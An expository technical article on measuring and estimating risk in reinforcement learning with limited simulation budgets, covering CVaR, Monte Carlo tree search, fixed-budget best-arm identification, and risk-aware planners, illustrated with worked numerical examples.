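# Estimating the Risk of Actions in Reinforcement Learning with Limited Computation

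## The decision problem and how risk is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents choose actions one after another and receive numerical rewards for the results. Most of its methods look for actions with a high average reward, but a driving policy or an investment strategy can do well on average and still carry a small chance of disaster. An agent that has to avoid disasters must estimate how bad the outcome of each available action could be and how likely the bad outcomes are. It usually does this by simulation, and it has to act long before it has simulated everything that might happen.

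### Actions, returns and policies

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For a car following another along a road, the state could include both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and the actions could be to accelerate, hold speed or brake. The next state is uncertain because the driver ahead may do several things. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

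A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return, G, is the total reward from now on, usually with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2019) defines the value of a state under a policy as the expected return from that state. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. The later policy affects risk as well as reward. For example, a narrow road is dangerous only if the driver does not slow down.

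An agent that judges actions by their discounted returns may treat a late disaster as a minor one. At γ = 0.95, a loss of 100 from a crash fifty steps from now counts as a loss of about 8. A horizon can have a similar effect. A rollout is one simulated future that starts with a chosen action and stops after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't include anything that goes wrong after the last step.

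An agent can learn about an action by trying it in the world or in a simulator. The literature calls both "exploration", but their consequences differ. A car that tests late braking on a real road may hit someone, whereas the same test in a simulator only uses a little computing time. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, give danger to the public and expense as reasons for testing automated vehicles in simulation. In a simulator, the agent can crash the car repeatedly without hurting anyone, and it should do so if it needs to learn about crashes. It is limited by its budget, which is the number of rollouts or the amount of computing time it can use before it must act.

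### Measures of risk

Suppose an action has three possible returns: 10 with probability 0.90, 0 with probability 0.08, and −100 with probability 0.02. Its mean return is 7, so an agent that compares only means would prefer it to an action that returns 6 for certain. Many people would prefer the certain 6. Explaining and quantifying that preference requires a measure of risk.

The oldest risk measure is the variance, the average squared distance of the return from its mean, which for this action is 241. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (Tan, Prashanth and Jagannathan, 2022) credits Harry Markowitz with the practice of ranking choices by a weighted mean minus the variance. Variance is a flawed measure of danger because it counts unusually good returns as well as bad ones. An action that nearly always returns 7 and occasionally returns 1,000 has an enormous variance, even though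 it never returns less than 7.

Failure probability is a simpler measure. It is the chance that the action, followed by the given policy, leads to an outcome the designer considers unacceptable. Innes and Ramamoorthy score each rollout with a safety metric, such as the smallest gap between two cars, and count the rollout as a failure when its score is at or below a threshold. If −100 is the unacceptable outcome in the small example, the failure probability is 0.02. The measure is easy to explain, but it ignores how bad a failure is and depends on which outcomes the designer counts as failures.

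Value at risk (VaR) and conditional value at risk (CVaR) both start from a tail fraction α, the share of worst outcomes to be looked at. VaR is the return at the edge of that share: the smallest x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least α. CVaR is the average return over the whole of the worst α share. For a discrete distribution, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, give a recipe that works by hand. Sort the outcomes from worst to best, add up probability times return until the probabilities reach α, count only the part of the last outcome that fits, and divide by α. With α = 0.05, the worst 5% of the example consists of the 2% at −100 and another 3% at 0:

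CVaR = (0.02 × (−100) + 0.03 × 0) / 0.05 = −40

The same sum gives the mean, 7, at α = 1 and −100 at α = 0.01, so lowering α moves the measure from the average toward the worst case. The table below compares the measures, first with the original outcomes and then with the worst outcome made ten times as bad.

| Measure | Worst return −100 | Worst return −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | −11 |
| Variance | 241 | 19,969 |
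| Failure probability | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| VaR (α = 0.05) | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR (α = 0.05) | −40 | −400 |

VaR does not change, because the disaster lies beyond the quantile that VaR reports. Tan and colleagues also note that VaR is not sub-additive, which means that spreading a risk can appear to increase it. Take two independent gambles that each lose 100 with probability 0.04. At α = 0.05, each has a VaR of zero loss. Held together, they lose at least 100 with probability 0.078, so the VaR of the pair is a loss of 100. CVaR is sub-additive, and this, together with a few other reasonable properties, makes it a coherent risk measure.

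CVaR can also take the form of an optimisation problem. Tan and colleagues state it for losses; for returns it reads

CVaR = max over ξ of { ξ − (1/α) E[max(ξ − G, 0)] }

where the best ξ is the VaR. In the example ξ = 0, and the formula gives 0 − 20 × (0.02 × 100) = −40, as before. The attraction is that an awkward average over a tail, whose edge the agent does not know, becomes an ordinary expectation with one extra number to tune.

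### Chance in the world and ignorance of its rules

The probabilities above describe outcome (aleatory) uncertainty, which remains even when the agent knows the rules of its environment perfectly. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from not knowing those rules. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats it as uncertainty about which MDP is the true one.

Two agents can assign an action the same probability of failure while differing in how certain they are of its failure rate. One agent might know that the action fails on average once in 1,000 attempts. Another might give equal weight to two models, one in which the action never fails and one in which it fails once in 500 attempts. Both agents put the chance of failure on the next attempt at 1 in 1,000. The first agent would learn nothing about the rate from real trials, but the second would learn which model is right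 after a few thousand. Over 1,000 attempts, the first agent also puts the probability of at least one failure at 63%, while the second puts it at 43%.

According to *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), model uncertainty shows an agent where exploration would be informative, while a risk-averse policy should respond to outcome uncertainty. The two are hard to separate in practice. The same paper argues that the variance of a learned return distribution mixes them when the agent meets situations unlike its training data, so an unfamiliar action can look like a volatile one. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) deliberately combine them in a "composite risk" that measures their joint effect, and prove that adding the two is a special case.

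A limited budget adds an error distinct from both kinds, because the agent may have a good simulator but run it too few times. More computation reduces this error but not model uncertainty, since more rollouts of a wrong simulator only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### Monte Carlo tree search

An agent that looks several steps ahead faces a tree of possible futures, which branches with every action and every chance event and soon becomes too large to examine. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds only a part of the tree, and spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide each iteration into four steps:

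1. Selection. Starting from the current state, the algorithm moves down the stored part of the tree, choosing an action at each level by a fixed rule, until it reaches the edge.
2. Expansion. It adds at least one new state to the tree.
3. Rollout. From there it plays on to the end with random or very simple choices, without storing the states it passes through.
4. Backup. It carries the resulting return back along the path to the root and updates the visit counts and average returns on the way.

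One pass through the four steps produces one complete simulated future, so it uses one rollout of the budget. The agent can stop after any pass and take the action with the best average so far.

The rule for the selection step is usually UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, introduced in 2006. In state s it selects the action a with the largest value of

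Q(s, a) + C √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

Here Q(s, a) is the average return from a so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there. The second term is a bonus for actions with few trials. Świechowski and colleagues give √2 as the usual starting value for the constant C when returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that in 100 visits to a state, the search has tried one action 80 times, with an average return of 0.6, and another 20 times, with an average return of 0.5. With C = √2, the first scores 0.6 + 0.34 = 0.94 and the second 0.5 + 0.68 = 1.18, so the search tries the second next, despite its lower average.

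Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted a method that rarely errs if stopped early and finds the best action given enough time. They tested their method, UCT, on random game trees, some with two moves per position and a depth of twenty, others with eight moves and a depth of eight. UCT settled on the correct move after about as many evaluations as alpha-beta, the classical game-search method, while uniform sampling levelled off at a substantial error rate.

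Their convergence proof has a gap. Shah and colleagues point out that it relies on the average returns inside the tree settling exponentially fast, although these averages depend on choices made further down and drift as the search proceeds. They replace the logarithmic bonus with one that grows as N(s)^¼ / N(s, a)^½ and prove that the error of the estimated value then shrinks as 1/√n over n rollouts, apart from a remainder due to the initial estimates at the edge of the tree. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds that this guarantee covered only environments without random transitions, and that later work extended it to environments with them, which is the case that matters for studying risk.

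In the position paper *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for an agent that plans as it goes. The bandit rule behind UCT suits a gambler who wins or loses money on every pull of a slot machine. A planning agent loses only computing time when it simulates a bad action, because only its final choice has consequences.

An agent concerned with risk needs to know more than an action's average return. Trinh and colleagues compare an action that always returns 5 with one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both have a mean of 5, so a search tree that stores only means assigns them the same value, although CVaR at any α up to 0.5 is 5 for the first and 0 for the second. Świechowski and colleagues report a related weakness in chess-like games. Some moves look excellent until the search finds the one reply that refutes them, and until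 then their high averages cause the search to keep exploring them.

### Why risk costs more rollouts than the mean

Storing the whole distribution of returns solves the problem only if the bad returns appear in the sample. Suppose an agent divides 10,000 rollouts equally among ten candidate actions, so each gets 1,000. Nine of the actions always return 9.5. The tenth fails with probability 0.001, returning −90, and otherwise returns 10. Its mean is 9.9, the highest of the ten, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is (0.001 × (−90) + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = 8, the lowest, so an agent that maximises CVaR should avoid it.

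The probability that 1,000 rollouts of the tenth action contain no failure is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the agent sees a thousand returns of 10, puts the CVaR at 10 and picks the only dangerous action it has. The other cases are these:

| Failures among 1,000 rollouts | Probability | Estimated mean (true value 9.9) | Estimated CVaR (true value 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 10.0 | 10 |
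| 1 | 37% | 9.9 | 8 |
| 2 | 18% | 9.8 | 6 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 9.7 or less | 4 or less |

From the same 1,000 rollouts, the estimated mean is within 0.1 of the true value 92% of the time, while the estimated CVaR is off by 2 or more 63% of the time. The usual estimate of CVaR averages only the worst αn returns, which is 50 of the 1,000 at α = 0.05. The other 950 are used only to determine where the tail begins. One more or one fewer failure therefore shifts the estimated mean by 0.1 and the estimated CVaR by 2.

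Since sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, an error twenty times as large takes 400 times as many rollouts to reduce to the same size. This factor is at most about 1/α² in large samples, and the example reaches that limit because all of its variation is in the tail. For normally distributed returns, the large-sample formula gives a factor of only about six at α = 0.05. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) makes the general point that CVaR is harder to estimate than a mean because it concerns a tail event. The error bounds that Tan and colleagues collect depend on the number of rollouts n through the product nα², so halving α at the same guaranteed accuracy takes four times as many rollouts.

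Failure probability has a similar price. If an action fails with probability p, the share of failures among n independent rollouts has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). Divided by p, this gives the relative error of the estimate:

relative error = √( (1−p) / (pn) )

For the tenth action, with p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the relative error is about 100%. Reducing it to 10% would require about 100,000 rollouts of that one action, ten times the agent's entire budget. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe a harder case, in which estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 1% takes 10¹⁰ simulations. At 10,000 rollouts a second, that would take more than eleven days.

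An action that has never failed in testing may still be dangerous. If its true failure probability is u, then n rollouts all succeed with probability (1−u)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper about small medical trials, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for u, which gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 1,000 successes, the agent can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, which is three times the true rate of the dangerous action. The nine harmless actions have the same record and the same upper limit. If the agent wants all ten limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each one rises to about 5.3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical reviewers against concluding from zero observed events that a treatment does not cause the suspected harm.

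Choosing among several actions makes things worse, since the agent will tend to choose the action with the luckiest sample. Suppose that each of ten actions fails once in 1,000 times on average, and the agent runs 1,000 rollouts of each. The probability that at least one action has no failures in its rollouts is about 99%. An agent that chose the action with the lowest observed failure rate would therefore nearly always choose one with an observed rate of zero and believe it was safe.

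UCT would divide the budget in much the same way here. If rewards are scaled so that −90 becomes 0 and 10 becomes 1, the means of 9.5 and 9.9 become 0.995 and 0.999. They differ by 0.004, while the exploration bonus after 1,000 tries is about 0.14, so the tenth action would get only about 5% more rollouts than the others. When the averages are further apart, UCT gives more rollouts to the action with the highest average and few to those with mediocre averages. This is sensible for an agent that maximises average reward, but a risk-averse agent may have too few rollouts to show that the action it ought to choose is safe.

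Failures in real systems can be too rare for plain sampling to measure. Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car that follows another at 70 km/h, 15 metres behind, and has to brake when the car in front stops. As a rough illustration, they suppose an obstacle detector that is right 99% of the time and causes a crash only if it misses twenty images in a row. If the misses are independent, the crash probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. In their experiment, which used a model of a real detector's errors, 10,000 plain simulations produced no crash, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 by the 3/n rule. With importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common and then corrects for it, they estimated the probability at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ from a final batch of 100 runs, though the standard error was nearly as large as the estimate.

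There is no agreement on how to allocate the budget when equal shares and plain sampling are inadequate. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla, 2019) compares the actions directly by adapting successive rejects, an algorithm that discards the weakest candidates in stages, to find the action with the best CVaR under a fixed budget. Trinh and colleagues search ahead with a tree that stores distributions instead of means and recomputes the CVaR at every step. They also describe an earlier algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, which maximises expected reward while keeping the CVaR of accumulated cost under a limit. When the simulator may be inaccurate, an agent can divide its effort among several models of the environment, as Eriksson and colleagues do with an ensemble of learners. Much work on safety testing, reviewed in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*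 (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020), deliberately searches for failures in order to find any failure, find the most likely one, or estimate the probability of failure.

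## Comparing actions with a fixed number of samples

An agent choosing one action does not need an accurate risk estimate for every action. Suppose three actions have CVaRs of −40, 5 and 6. The agent can misjudge the first by 20 and still choose correctly, but an error slightly above 1 in either of the others can change its choice. It therefore makes sense to use rollouts on the actions whose ranking is in doubt and accept poor estimates of the rest.

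With two actions, the estimated difference between their means has variance σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the returns and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rollouts. *Open Problem* (Qin, 2022) reports that when returns are normally distributed with known variances, it is best to split the rollouts in proportion to the standard deviations. If these are 3 and 1, an agent with 1,000 rollouts should run 750 of the first action and 250 of the second. An agent that split its rollouts equally would need 1,250 to compare the two as precisely. With more than two actions, the best split also depends on the gaps between their means, and the agent knows neither the gaps nor the variances when it starts.

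### Best-arm identification

Machine-learning researchers call this problem best-arm identification, after a slot machine with several arms, while statisticians and operations researchers use other names, such as ranking and selection. Pulling an arm corresponds to running one rollout of an action, and the agent is judged only on its final choice. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual versions. In the fixed-confidence version, the agent samples until it can guarantee that its answer is wrong with probability at most δ, a limit it sets in advance. In the fixed-budget version, the agent has a set number of samples and must then name an action, however weak the evidence. An agent that must act soon faces this second version and has no such guarantee about its choice.

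Less is known about the fixed-budget version. According to Qin, researchers know how many samples the best fixed-confidence algorithm needs on any problem as δ approaches zero, but have no comparable result for fixed budgets. Qin also left open whether any fixed-budget algorithm other than equal division does at least as well on every problem.

Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the fixed-budget version needs no more samples than the fixed-confidence version, up to logarithmic factors. Their method, FC2FB, turns any suitable fixed-confidence algorithm into a fixed-budget one. It divides the budget equally among several attempts and runs the algorithm in each, starting with a very small δ and increasing it each time. It stops any attempt that exceeds its share of the budget and returns the first answer it gets. With four actions, 1,000 samples and one of the paper's recommended settings,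 FC2FB would make up to seven attempts of at most 142 samples each, with δ rising from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 1/2.

Every attempt starts afresh, which Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge makes the method less practical for small problems. They tested it on 32 arms with normally distributed rewards, where the second-best arm's mean was 0.1 below the best arm's and the other arms' means were 0.8 below it. They compared it with two versions of sequential halving, which discards half of the remaining arms in each round. Over 5,000 trials at each budget, their method chose the wrong arm less often than either version, except at the smallest budget of 1,000 samples. Both the proof and the experiments concern mean reward.

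### Successive rejects and CVaR-SR

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos published a simpler fixed-budget algorithm, successive rejects, in 2010. With K actions it has K − 1 phases. In each phase, the agent runs the same number of new rollouts for every remaining action, recomputes the estimates from all the rollouts so far, and discards the action with the worst estimate. The last action left is its choice. By the end of phase k, each remaining action has had

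n_k = (n − K) / ( L (K + 1 − k) ) rollouts, rounded up, where L = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

and n is the budget. Prashanth and colleagues keep these phases in CVaR-SR and replace the estimated mean with the estimated CVaR. For four actions and 1,000 rollouts, L is about 1.58 and the phases are as follows.

| Phase | Actions left | New rollouts per action | Total per action | Observations in the worst 5% |
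|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 158 | 158 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 52 | 210 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 105 | 315 | 15.8 |

The algorithm uses 998 rollouts. The last two actions get 315 each, compared with 250 under equal division, because the agent has stopped sampling the other two. The drawback is that the agent cannot reverse its first rejection, which is based on about eight tail observations per action at α = 0.05 and would be based on one or two at α = 0.01.

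Tan and colleagues point out a practical advantage of this family of algorithms. Successive rejects, for example, uses only the order of the estimates, whereas methods that compute confidence intervals need constants that describe the return distributions, and an agent rarely has those constants.

The order can still be wrong when failures are rare. Suppose three of the four actions are safe ones from the earlier example, which always return 9.5, and the fourth is the dangerous one, which returns −90 about once in 1,000 rollouts. A single failure lowers the dangerous action's estimated CVaR enough for CVaR-SR to discard it at the end of that phase. If none of its 315 rollouts fails, its estimate is higher than those of the safe actions and the agent chooses it. This happens 73% of the time, compared with 78% under equal division. Moving rollouts to the leading actions helps only a little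 here because 65 more rollouts are unlikely to produce a failure.

### What the guarantees depend on

Prashanth and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that CVaR-SR chooses the wrong action. With α as the tail fraction, it has the form

P(wrong choice) ≤ C K² exp( −(n − K) α G / (H L) )

where C is a fixed number and G depends on the spread and tails of the returns. The paper states the bound with the largest G among the actions, but the proof requires the smallest. H measures how hard the actions are to tell apart:

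H = max over i ≥ 2 of i / min(Δᵢ/2, Δᵢ²/4)

Here Δᵢ is the gap between the best CVaR and the i-th best. With four actions and gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2, the three ratios are 32, 12 and 4, so H is 32, the ratio for the second-best action. If all three gaps are 0.5, H is 64. For gaps below 2, halving every gap multiplies H by four, so the agent needs about four times as many rollouts for the same guarantee. Lowering α increases the number of rollouts needed by more than the formula suggests, because G is itself proportional to α when α is small. The exponent then shrinks in proportion to α², so moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% takes about 25 times as many rollouts.

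The proof relies on concentration bounds, which limit the probability that an estimated CVaR is off by more than ε. These bounds depend on how fast the probability of a return falls as the return gets more extreme. It falls at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, often as a power of the return's size, as in a Pareto distribution. Heavy-tailed distributions may not have a finite variance, so the bounds assume only that the average of |G|ᵖ is finite for some p above 1, where G is again the return.

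Prashanth and colleagues prove the bounds in the middle three rows of the table below. Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020), in *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, quote an older bound for returns within known limits and prove the bound in the last row. The constants c and C differ from row to row.

| Assumption about returns | Estimate of CVaR | Probability of an error above ε is at most |
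|---|---|---|
| Always between a and b | Ordinary | 6 exp( −nαε² / (11(b − a)²) ) |
| Light-tailed, with ε small | Ordinary | 6 exp( −c nα²ε² ) |
| Finite average of G² | Truncated | 8 exp( −c nα²ε² ) |
| Finite average of \|G\|ᵖ, 1 < p < 2 | Truncated | 8 exp( −c n(αε)^(p/(p−1)) ) |
| Finite average of \|G\|ᵖ, 1 < p ≤ 2 | Ordinary | about C / n^(p−1) |

A truncated estimate leaves out or caps extreme observations. At p = 1.5, its bound depends on (αε)³, so halving α requires eight times as many rollouts. The ordinary estimate does much worse with heavy tails: at p = 1.5, its bound falls only as 1/√n, so halving the bound requires four times as many rollouts. Kagrecha and colleagues show that this slow decline is close to the actual rate for Pareto distributions. Known limits on the return help because they restrict how much any single observation can distort the estimate, and the exponent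 in the bound then contains α instead of α².

An agent cannot use such bounds to set its budget, because most contain constants it does not know and the rest are very loose. Tan and colleagues give an explicit bound for a class of light-tailed distributions. For normally distributed returns at α = 0.05, this bound requires more than 60 million rollouts to guarantee an error below half a standard deviation with 95% confidence, while the large-sample formula gives an estimate of roughly 100. Prashanth and colleagues report no experiments with CVaR-SR, so their paper shows how the difficulty grows but not how often the algorithm errs with a realistic budget.

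### Mixing mean and CVaR when tails are heavy

Kagrecha and colleagues study agents that care about both average reward and risk. For returns, their objective amounts to choosing the action with the highest value of

w₁ × mean + w₂ × CVaR

with weights that the designer sets. In the four-action example, the dangerous action has a mean of 9.9 and a CVaR of 8, and the safe ones have 9.5 for both. If the weights add up to 1, the dangerous action is the right choice as long as the weight on CVaR is below about 0.21. Kagrecha and colleagues concede that it is not always clear which weights to use, and they suggest a limit on risk as an alternative.

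Their main theorem concerns algorithms that have no information about the tails. They show that if such an algorithm's probability of error tends to zero on every problem in which |G|ᵖ has a finite average for some p above 1, then that probability cannot fall exponentially when the best action's losses have a power-law tail.

The proof changes the best action's distribution far out in the tail, in a region the agent rarely samples. Suppose the probability of a loss above x is 1/x², so the average loss is 2. Multiplying the probability of every loss above 100 million by 10¹², and shrinking the other probabilities slightly so the total stays at 1, gives losses of that size a probability of 1 in 10,000. They add at least 10,000 to the average loss, which makes the best action the worst. Yet 1,000 rollouts would contain none of these losses 90% of the time. An algorithm that must eventually choose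 correctly in both versions therefore cannot quickly reach high confidence in either.

The theorem does not strictly apply to a simulator with bounded rewards and a fixed horizon, because the simulator's returns cannot have a power-law tail. But the practical difficulty remains, as the example of the action that fails once in 1,000 attempts shows.

Kagrecha and colleagues propose two estimates that bring the decline in error close to exponential:

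- The capped estimate replaces any loss or gain larger than b with b. The cap grows with the number of rollouts, for instance as n^0.3.
- The median estimate divides the rollouts into bins, computes the CVaR in each bin and takes the median of the results.

Both limit the influence of extreme observations, which makes them robust but is a weakness for a risk-averse agent. In the first phase of the four-action example, n is 158 and the cap is about 4.6, so a loss of 90 would count as a loss of 4.6 unless the agent rescaled its returns or raised the cap. The median estimate would use about 35 bins, and a failure in one of them would not change the median. The guarantees hold only above a minimum budget, which depends on the problem and is unknown to the agent.

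The experiments used ten actions, α = 0.05, the phases of successive rejects and 50,000 runs at each budget. When losses followed exponential distributions, with a CVaR of 2.85 for the best action and 3.00 for the rest, the capped and ordinary estimates performed about equally well and the median estimate did worse. With heavy-tailed losses and CVaRs of 2.55 and 3.00, the ordinary estimate was clearly the worst.

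Another experiment tested a cap computed from assumptions about the distributions. Five actions had heavy tails and five, including the best, had light tails. With correct values for p, for the limit on the average of |G|ᵖ and for the smallest gap, the formula gives a cap of about 13. Kagrecha and colleagues then changed p from 1.9 to 2, the limit from 0.057 to 0.05 and the gap from 0.45 to 0.6, which lowers the cap to about 6.7. With these slightly wrong values, the algorithm performed very poorly. When they added T^0.3 to the wrong cap, where T is the budget, it did nearly as well as with the correct cap.

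They also tried the mixed objective. With a weight of 0.9 on the mean, the best action had a heavier tail than the others, and a slowly growing cap helped the agent find it. The same cap made the agent err more often when the weight of 0.9 was on CVaR and the best action had a lighter tail. Capping lowers the estimated risk of heavy-tailed actions more than that of lighter-tailed ones, so it biases the comparison toward the actions that a risk-averse agent most needs to avoid.

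FC2FB may also give a fixed-budget algorithm for risk. Its proof uses only the guarantees on the error and stopping time of the original fixed-confidence algorithm, so the same argument should work for CVaR. Kagrecha and colleagues cite a fixed-confidence algorithm for the mean–CVaR objective, but it is optimal only in the limit as δ approaches zero. Balagopalan and colleagues say they cannot analyse FC2FB with algorithms whose stopping-time guarantees hold only in such a limit. In 2022, Tan and colleagues found much less research on identifying the best action under risk than under the mean, and found that all the research on risk concerned VaR or CVaR.

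### Allocating exploration when actions lead to further choices

The methods above treat the return of a rollout as a single number. In a Markov decision process, however, the return of braking now depends on the states that follow and on what the agent does in them. Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, work out how errors about later steps affect the comparison of actions at an earlier one. For a large number of observations n, the variance of the estimated difference between two action values is approximately

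(1/n) × the sum over all pairs (s, a) of m(s, a)² v(s, a) / w(s, a)

In this formula, v(s, a) is the variance of the outcome of taking action a in state s for one step, where the outcome includes both the reward and the discounted value of the next state. The factor w(s, a) is the share of the agent's observations that go to that pair, and m(s, a) is the difference in how often the two actions being compared later lead to it, with later visits discounted. The agent should observe a noisy state many times, even if it is many steps away, when one action leads there and the other does not. If both actions lead there equally often, the state has no effect on the comparison.

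Their exploration method, Q-OCBA, finds the comparison that is hardest to settle, the one with the smallest squared gap relative to its variance. It then chooses the shares w(s, a) to make this comparison as easy as possible. The name refers to optimal computing budget allocation, an older method for choosing among simulated designs. The gaps and variances are unknown at first, so the agent explores to estimate them before computing its allocation. The allocation must also be achievable in the environment, because the agent can observe a state only as often as some policy can reach it.

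Zhu and colleagues tested Q-OCBA on RiverSwim, a problem with six states in a row, in which the agent swims left or right and finds rewards only at the two ends. Each method first used 30% of its observations for random exploration. The table shows how often Q-OCBA and the best of four other methods identified the optimal policy in 1,000 repetitions. Zhu and colleagues had tuned three of those four methods to give their best results.

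| Reward at the left end | Observations | Q-OCBA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 87% | 95% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 55% | 33% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 84% | 45% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 100% | 94% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 100% | 94% |

Q-OCBA had a large advantage in two of the three cases with few observations. In the third, it did worse than a simple rule that took the action that looked best 80% of the time and a random one otherwise. The comparison somewhat favours Q-OCBA, because two of the other methods, UCRL2 and PSRL, are designed to collect reward while learning, whereas Q-OCBA is designed only to find the best policy by the end.

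A separate test on the six-state problem supports the idea that choosing good actions takes less data than estimating their values accurately. With 10,000 observations, confidence intervals that should have contained the true action values 95% of the time did so only 77% of the time. Q-OCBA found the optimal policy in essentially every repetition with the same number of observations, although the confidence interval test used a different exploration policy.

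Everything above concerns mean value. A version for CVaR would have to estimate the variance of the tail, and that estimate could be badly wrong when failures are rare. In the four-action example, there is an 85% chance that 158 rollouts of the dangerous action contain no failure. The agent would then estimate the action's variance as zero and have no reason to run it again.

### When the later policy is still changing

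Best-arm identification assumes that all rollouts of an action are independent draws from one distribution. This is true if the agent follows a fixed policy after the action, but not if it is still working out what to do next. In that case, the agent follows the action with poor choices in early rollouts and good ones in later rollouts.

Old failures distort CVaR for much longer than they distort the mean. Suppose a car simulates changing lanes. In the first 50 rollouts, it brakes too late after the change and crashes five times, each with a return of −90. It then learns to brake earlier, and every further rollout returns 10. After 158 rollouts, the estimated mean is 6.8 and the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is −53, although the true value of both is now 10. If the alternative action always returns 9.5, the estimated mean for changing lanes exceeds that after about 1,000 rollouts, but the estimated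 CVaR takes about 20,000. CVaR-SR would have discarded the lane change, which is the better action, long before then.

Before comparing actions, the agent could fix the policy it will follow after the first action. The guarantees then apply, but only for that policy, and an action that looks dangerous under it may be safe under a better one. Alternatively, the agent could discard old rollouts whenever its policy improves, but this leaves it with even fewer tail observations.

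Q-OCBA partly avoids the problem because it stores the outcome of each step instead of whole returns. The outcome of braking at a certain speed and distance remains valid evidence after the policy changes, so the agent can recompute every action value from the same data. This requires enough observations of every relevant state and action, which is feasible with six states but not with the number of situations a car can encounter. For a version of RiverSwim with 31 states, Zhu and colleagues estimated values at every third state and interpolated between them. With 10,000 observations, their 95% intervals for the action values contained the true value only 53% of the time, and it took 100,000 observations to reach 95%. Larger problems usually need a search tree, where the agent improves its later choices while it evaluates the earlier ones, so the estimates drift as the policy changes.

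## Searching ahead for the action with the best worst cases

If a search tree stores the distribution of each action's returns instead of the average, the agent can compute the CVaR of every action at every level. It can then use CVaR to choose actions both during the search and when it acts. Trinh and colleagues do this in two planners, CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) and PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism).

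Earlier planners also stored distributions, but mostly as bell curves. Trinh and colleagues mention DNG-MCTS (2013) and W-MCTS (2025). A bell curve misrepresents an action that fails rarely but badly. The dangerous action in the earlier examples returns −90 once in 1,000 times and 10 otherwise, so the worst 0.1% of its returns average −90. A bell curve with the same mean and variance puts that average at about −1. *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) keeps a bootstrap distribution at each node, which is a set of estimates from randomly resampled data, and evaluates actions by the return of the whole episode. CATSO and PATSO store the simulated values themselves, exactly or approximately.

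### How CATSO and PATSO search

A rollout goes down the tree in the usual way. On the way back up, the planner computes one sample for each action on the path:

sample = r + γ V(s′)

Here r is the reward for that step and V(s′) is the current estimate of the next state's value. The two planners differ only in how they store these samples.

CATSO gives each action a grid of possible returns, for example from −90 to 10 in steps of 1, with a counter for each. Every counter starts at 1, and each sample adds 1 to the nearest counter. PATSO instead stores each new value as a "particle" with a weight of 1, and adds 1 to the weight when the same value comes up again. The number of particles can grow with every visit, so Trinh and colleagues also describe a capped version that, when full, merges the two closest particles into one at their weighted average.

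During the search, both planners choose actions by Thompson sampling, which means acting on a random draw from what the agent currently believes. For each action, the planner goes through three steps:

1. It draws a random set of probabilities for the stored returns from a Dirichlet distribution, using the counters or weights as parameters.
2. It computes the CVaR of the distribution it has drawn.
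3. It adds Shah and colleagues' exploration bonus, C N(s)^¼ / N(s, a)^½.

It then follows the action with the highest total.

The Dirichlet draws vary a lot when an action has few visits and vary less as visits accumulate. Suppose PATSO has tried an action ten times, with nine returns of 10 and one of 0. The stored weights give a CVaR of 6 at α = 0.25. A draw that gives the return of 0 a probability of 0.05 would give a CVaR of 8, and a draw that gives it 0.2 would give a CVaR of 2. After 1,000 visits with the same proportions, about two-thirds of the draws would give a CVaR between 5.6 and 6.4.

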